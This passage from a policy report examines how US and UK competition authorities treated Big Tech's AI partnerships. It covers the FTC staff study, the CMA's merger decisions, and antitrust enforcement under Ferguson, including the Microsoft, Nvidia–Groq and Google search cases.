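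The documents also give only mixed support to ICLE's claim that partnerships add competitors. One cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was good enough, which fits ICLE's hope that incumbents would use partnerships to catch up. But executives at one company agreed that it made no sense to pay twice for generative AI after investing in a partner. If an incumbent drops its own model for that reason, the deal strengthens the partner but removes the incumbent's model as a competitor.

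### How ICLE's claims fare against the FTC's evidence

ICLE was right about formal control of Anthropic, since public reports cited by the staff describe both Amazon's and Google's shares as non-voting. The findings also support ICLE's account of what developers gained: discounted computing power, technical help and access to business customers through their partners' clouds. One company wrote in internal documents that such partnerships were an important way for developers to get enough computing power to stay ahead. It also believed that only a few developers could go beyond the best existing models, which is less encouraging for those without a partner.

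The findings weaken ICLE's statement that none of the three deals it discussed involved "competitively significant behavioral commitments". Auer and Zúñiga supported this statement by saying there were no reports of exclusivity or limits on outsiders' access to the models. That may be true, but a promise to spend $4 billion with one supplier is also a commitment, and it can affect competition among cloud companies. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported the promise in November 2023, so lack of access to the contracts does not explain the omission.

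The FTC's staff also wrote that "multiple" partnerships restricted what the developer could share with other cloud companies. They studied only three partnerships, two of them with Anthropic, so at least one of the restricted partnerships must have involved Anthropic. But it could have been Anthropic's partnership with Google, which ICLE had not defended.

ICLE's central claim, that the deals do not harm competition, is still untested. The FTC staff wrote that testing for such harm was beyond the scope of their study and would need evidence from other companies. Khan was more confident when the study came out. The FTC quoted her as saying it showed how partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of key inputs, although the staff had shown only how this could happen and not that it had.

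### How the CMA decided

By March 2025 the CMA had considered all five deals that ICLE or the FTC had examined. It blocked none and sent none to an in-depth investigation.

| Deal | Examined by | CMA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | ICLE | 17 May 2024: no material influence |
| Microsoft–Inflection | ICLE | 4 September 2024: a merger, but cleared |
| Amazon–Anthropic | ICLE and FTC | 27 September 2024: did not qualify as a merger |
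| Google–Anthropic | FTC | 19 November 2024: did not qualify as a merger |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | FTC | 5 March 2025: did not qualify as a merger |

These results support ICLE more than its opponents, but a deal that does not qualify as a merger may still harm competition. In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA confirmed that Amazon's investment could convert only into non-voting shares and that its cloud, distribution and licensing agreements were non-exclusive. It also found that Amazon had the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, a right Auer and Zúñiga had not mentioned. The CMA did not decide whether these terms gave Amazon material influence over Anthropic. It closed the case because Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million and the two companies together supplied less than 25% of any relevant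 product or service in the UK.

The CMA's Inflection decision rejected ICLE's reading of the law, although the outcome was in ICLE's favour. Auer and Zúñiga had written that UK merger law did not cover Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's founders, and ICLE made a similar remark in its filing to the DOJ on 15 July 2024. The CMA's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024) opened the next day. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* concluded that Microsoft had hired almost the whole team, not only two founders. Together with the licence, this let the team continue Inflection's work inside Microsoft, so the CMA treated the deal as a merger. It added that hiring a team with the relevant know-how might count as a merger even without other assets.

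The CMA cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. Its chatbot, Pi, had a very small share of UK visits and had failed to build or keep a large audience. Rivals did not see its focus on emotional intelligence as much of a threat, and its plans to sell models to businesses were at an early stage. ICLE was right that this deal was unlikely to harm competition, but the CMA's reasoning would not justify clearing a similar deal for a successful developer.

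In its analysis of Inflection, the CMA counted ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's business, reasoning that Microsoft had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since investing in 2019. This is the clearest support for the agencies' view that a partner can have real influence without owning the company. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) nevertheless concluded that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation. According to the law firm Macfarlanes' *Open and shut*, the CMA took 15 months to decide, and important parts of the partnership changed in the meantime.

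### Later changes and ICLE's second paper

In November 2024, soon after the CMA closed its case, Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic. The figure of about 22% is based on the first $4 billion and an earlier valuation, so it is of little use for judging the later deal. Anthropic also made Amazon's cloud its primary provider for training models and agreed to train future models on Amazon's chips, which could make it harder to leave Amazon. But Google was also an investor and cloud supplier, which gave Anthropic an alternative if Amazon's terms became too harsh.

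ICLE's later white paper, *AI Partnerships and Competition: Damned if You Buy, Damned if You Don't*, accepts ARTICLE 19's complaint that companies often structure partnerships to avoid the usual thresholds for merger review. But it argues that partnerships usually help competition because they give start-ups money, infrastructure and customers. It warns that extending merger rules to partnerships that don't give one company control over the other would create legal uncertainty and discourage useful deals.

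The paper cites new entrants, falling prices and growing rivalry as evidence that AI markets are still competitive. The OECD's figures on developers and prices support this, but they cannot show whether competition grew because of the partnerships or despite them. A better test would compare what developers with and without a Big Tech partner paid for chips and how long they waited for them. The FTC could not make that comparison in its study because it collected documents only from companies in the partnerships.

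## How did US enforcement change after Khan?

The FTC published its staff report on AI partnerships on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency and Andrew Ferguson replaced Khan as chair. All five commissioners voted to release it. The two Republicans, Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from one section, "areas to watch", which set out the staff's three concerns about the partnerships.

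### What Ferguson and Holyoak objected to

Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, thought that Congress, state officials and the public deserved to know how the partnerships worked, but he objected to the section with predictions, which he called speculation. The staff had finished within a year and had looked at only three deals between five companies. He accepted that speed may have been necessary in such a fast-moving industry, but thought so limited a study could not support broad conclusions about AI, or even about the three deals, and noted that the staff had acknowledged this. He advised people to skip the section or read it with "tremendous skepticism".

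That is fair to the staff's forecasts but less fair to the facts behind them, because the staff had based their concerns partly on the companies' own documents about scarce chips and what a cloud company could learn from its partner.

Holyoak had opposed publishing an earlier FTC study of the companies that manage prescription drug benefits. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, supported this one because it described the partnerships in more detail than anyone outside them had seen. She thought it left "no doubt" that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play significant roles in shaping AI markets. She shared Ferguson's concerns about the disputed section and suggested that future study instead examine whether contracts between cloud companies and AI developers restrict free speech in consumer products.

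Ferguson's demand for evidence resembles Auer's. *Don't Believe the Hype* had called for more than "hypothetical risks" before an agency brings a case, and Ferguson applied a similar standard to a staff report, which imposes no penalties. He also feared that hasty regulation could "strangle this nascent technology in its cradle" or drive it to hostile countries. ICLE had already raised the risk of stifling the technology in its argument about false positives.

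On Big Tech, however, Ferguson was closer to Khan. He wrote that AI might be the greatest challenge to the large technology firms since they became dominant, and that the FTC must remain a "vigilant competition watchman" to keep those firms from blunting the challenge by controlling AI innovators. The joint statement of July 2024 had described almost the same danger, and Auer and Zúñiga had answered that the investors' stakes were too small to give them control. Holyoak was interested in speech, which is not part of Auer's case about prices, products and innovation. Neither commissioner's statement cites Auer or ICLE, and the resemblance alone is not evidence that Auer or ICLE influenced either commissioner.

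### What the White House changed

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI, in which Biden had encouraged the FTC to use its existing powers to ensure fair competition in the industry. In August 2025 he also revoked Biden's 2021 order on competition, which had set out a government-wide campaign against concentrated markets. Neither revocation changed the antitrust statutes, so the agencies kept the legal powers they had under Khan but no longer had a presidential instruction to use them for these purposes.

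*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, came closer to changing the substance of enforcement. The administration called for a review of all FTC investigations begun under Biden, to ensure that they did not advance "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation", and for a review of the FTC's past orders. Auer and his colleagues had also worried that antitrust enforcement would discourage innovation, but the plan covered consumer protection too.

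One result came in December 2025, when the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce false customer reviews. Ferguson and Holyoak had dissented from that order. The order concerned consumer protection, not partnerships or market power.

Trump signed another order that month, on a national policy framework for AI, which was aimed mainly at state laws. He told the FTC to explain how the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI models, and when it overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful answers. He gave the agency no new instructions on mergers or monopolies.

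### Did the theory of harm change?

A new administration can change its priorities without changing its theory of harm, its account of how a practice or deal would reduce competition and hurt consumers. Holyoak (2025) gave the fullest account of her own theory in *Antitrust and AI*, a speech on 3 June 2025, speaking for herself and not for the FTC. She began, much like ICLE in its July filing, with the difficulty of defining markets. She asked whether AI tools compete with search engines, photo-editing software, doctors, teachers or lawyers. She said enforcers had little experience with a technology that might be both an essential input for almost every company and a competitor to it.

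Holyoak also agreed with Auer about the state of the market, calling it "a competition enthusiast's paradise", but she did not expect it to last. Developing a large model requires energy, advanced chips and highly skilled people, all of which are scarce. She also described a version of the data-network effect that Manne and Auer had criticised, in which outside developers as well as data make a model more attractive to customers. Industries with high fixed costs and such network effects tend to consolidate around a few firms, and she thought the pressure to consolidate would grow once investors tired of financing unprofitable products.

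Her forecast depends on investors losing patience, so the growing number of developers in the OECD's figures does not disprove it. But she offered no evidence from AI markets that consolidation had begun.

Holyoak was particularly worried that companies would attract developers with cheap or free access to a model, then restrict access or raise fees once they were dominant. Economists call this strategy "open early/closed late". FTC staff had warned of it in June 2023, when Khan was chair, and at least Holyoak shared their concern after the leadership changed.

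Her recommendations were closer to Auer's. She said the agencies enforce the law and do not regulate industries, and that they should avoid setting rules in advance on how companies compete or how many competitors a market should have. She wanted them to leave a company alone if it wins by offering a better product, but to act if it excludes its rivals.

### The Microsoft investigation

Khan opened a broad investigation into Microsoft near the end of her time at the FTC, and Ferguson continued it. In late 2024, the FTC ordered Microsoft to hand over information on its AI business from as far back as 2016, including what it cost to train models and obtain data. According to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026), about a third of the questions concerned AI. They reflected a suspicion that Microsoft had cancelled some of its own AI work after investing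 in OpenAI, which would have removed a possible competitor.

Auer and Zúñiga's point about minority stakes does not answer that suspicion. Microsoft could drop its own project without having any control over OpenAI.

Most of the other questions were about software licensing. The FTC wanted to know whether Microsoft makes it harder or more expensive to run Windows, Office and other products on rival companies' clouds. It was also looking at how Microsoft bundles AI and security software with Windows and Office. Bloomberg compared this with the Justice Department's 1990s case over Microsoft building its Internet Explorer browser into Windows to weaken a rival, Netscape. Microsoft has loosened some of its licensing terms, especially for smaller European cloud companies, and says some of the remaining differences between clouds are due to technology.

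By February 2026, the FTC had demanded information from at least six of Microsoft's competitors. This was an important step because the staff who wrote the partnerships report had heard only from companies that were part of the deals. Competitors can provide evidence on whether Microsoft's conduct took customers from them or raised their costs. The demands came seven months after the AI Action Plan, so the review of Biden-era investigations had evidently not ended the Microsoft investigation.

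The FTC had made no final decision by then. The Verge later obtained further details suggesting that the agency was especially interested in whether Microsoft had used its cloud business to exclude rivals, and in the company's role in the AI industry (techyes, *Microsoft ftc antitrust investigation cloud ai*, 2026).

### Nvidia and the hiring of Groq's leaders

The Justice Department also continued its investigation of Nvidia, which began under Biden. The investigation covers Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips, including whether it pressured buyers. Auer had told Quartz in June 2024 that he expected a case against Nvidia to focus on its business practices, which are part of the investigation.

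Under Trump, the department also began investigating a deal that resembles Microsoft's with Inflection. In December 2025, Nvidia announced a $20 billion agreement with Groq, which designs chips for running trained AI models. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired several executives, including the founder, Jonathan Ross, but did not buy the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, relays a *New York Times* report that the department opened its inquiry soon afterwards and sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The department is examining whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid merger review, as the FTC did with Microsoft's Inflection deal under Khan.

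The Justice Department may find it hard to prove that the deal worked like a merger, since it was not one on paper: a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control of a company, and Groq still exists. The UK's CMA had treated the Inflection deal as a merger, but the Justice Department has to make its argument under US law. Nvidia's spokesperson called the Groq deal an example of the American system working "as designed". Stanciuc observes that the spokesperson defended the outcome without explaining why Nvidia chose the structure, and that Groq may no longer be able to compete as it did before. If investigators find wrongdoing, they could seek fines, but they are unlikely to make Nvidia undo the deal.

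In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open AI models and data, for $12.9 billion. This is an ordinary acquisition, so the government does not have to prove that it amounts to a merger. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, says the Justice Department has asked whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether it could use the platform against its rivals. Khan and her fellow signatories raised the same concern about distribution in 2024. The deal also affects one of ICLE's arguments, because open models can restrain the prices of closed ones only if developers can easily find and download them. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

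Neither agency appears to have sued over an AI partnership. The latest reports on Microsoft and Nvidia describe only investigations.

### AI in the Google search case

The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020, during Trump's first term, and the case has led to a court order that covers AI. The department won in August 2024 and that November proposed making Google sell its investments in AI companies, including its stake in Anthropic. In March 2025, after Trump returned to office, it dropped this demand and asked instead for advance notice of future investments. It cited the risk of unintended consequences in a changing industry, which Auer and his colleagues had also given as a reason to leave AI investments alone. The department still wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser.

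Judge Amit Mehta decided on the remedies in September 2025. He refused to order the sale of Chrome, partly because AI companies had become more serious challengers to Google than traditional search companies had been for decades. But he feared that Google could protect its position in AI with the methods it had used in search, so he barred exclusive distribution contracts for its Gemini app as well as for its search engine. He also ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. Google appealed in January 2026.

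The ruling gives some support to both sides. Mehta treated competition from AI as a reason for restraint, as Auer would, but he also acted before Google had become dominant in AI. Manne and Auer distrusted remedies like the order to share data, but they acknowledged in a footnote that sharing can help consumers when one company is far ahead, as Google was in search.

### Cooperation between competitors

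Khan's FTC and Kanter's Antitrust Division withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, leaving companies without general guidance on which joint projects were lawful. On 23 February 2026, the two agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover. In the Justice Department's announcement, Omeed Assefi, the Antitrust Division's acting head, said that collaborations that help competition are "not only permissible but also encouraged". Ferguson said that his predecessors had withdrawn the old guidelines "entirely out of spite and resentment".

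The tone clearly changed, but the agencies were only considering new guidance, and they still warned that some collaborations could harm competition. They asked about joint licensing, conditional dealing with competitors, algorithmic pricing and data sharing. They did not single out AI partnerships, but guidance on these subjects could matter to a cloud company that supplies AI developers and also sells its own models.

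In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an antitrust exemption that would let competitors agree to slow AI development for safety reasons. Ferguson replied within days that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an exemption. He thought such companies were asking for barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Under Khan, the FTC had mainly worried about the incumbents Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Ferguson was now applying the same suspicion to the AI developers themselves. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration had taken a similar view.

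The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported on 30 September that the agency had begun the inquiry earlier in the year and would soon demand information. OpenAI and Anthropic were also in Khan's study of partnerships, but Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, describes the new inquiry as an investigation of harm to consumers.

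### Staff and political control

The FTC's capacity to pursue these cases came into question early in Ferguson's chairmanship. In March 2025, the agency asked a judge to delay a trial over Amazon's Prime subscriptions because it was short of resources, then quickly withdrew the claim that the shortage would affect its readiness, according to Fortune (2025). It was still pursuing older antitrust cases against Meta and Amazon. It later lost the Meta case and appealed.

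Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. A later Supreme Court decision weakened the agency's independence and left it as answerable to the White House as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. Ferguson said in September 2026 that Trump would set the federal government's AI policy. The president therefore has more power to stop or encourage an investigation than when Khan ordered the partnerships study, even where the agencies' theory of harm has not changed.
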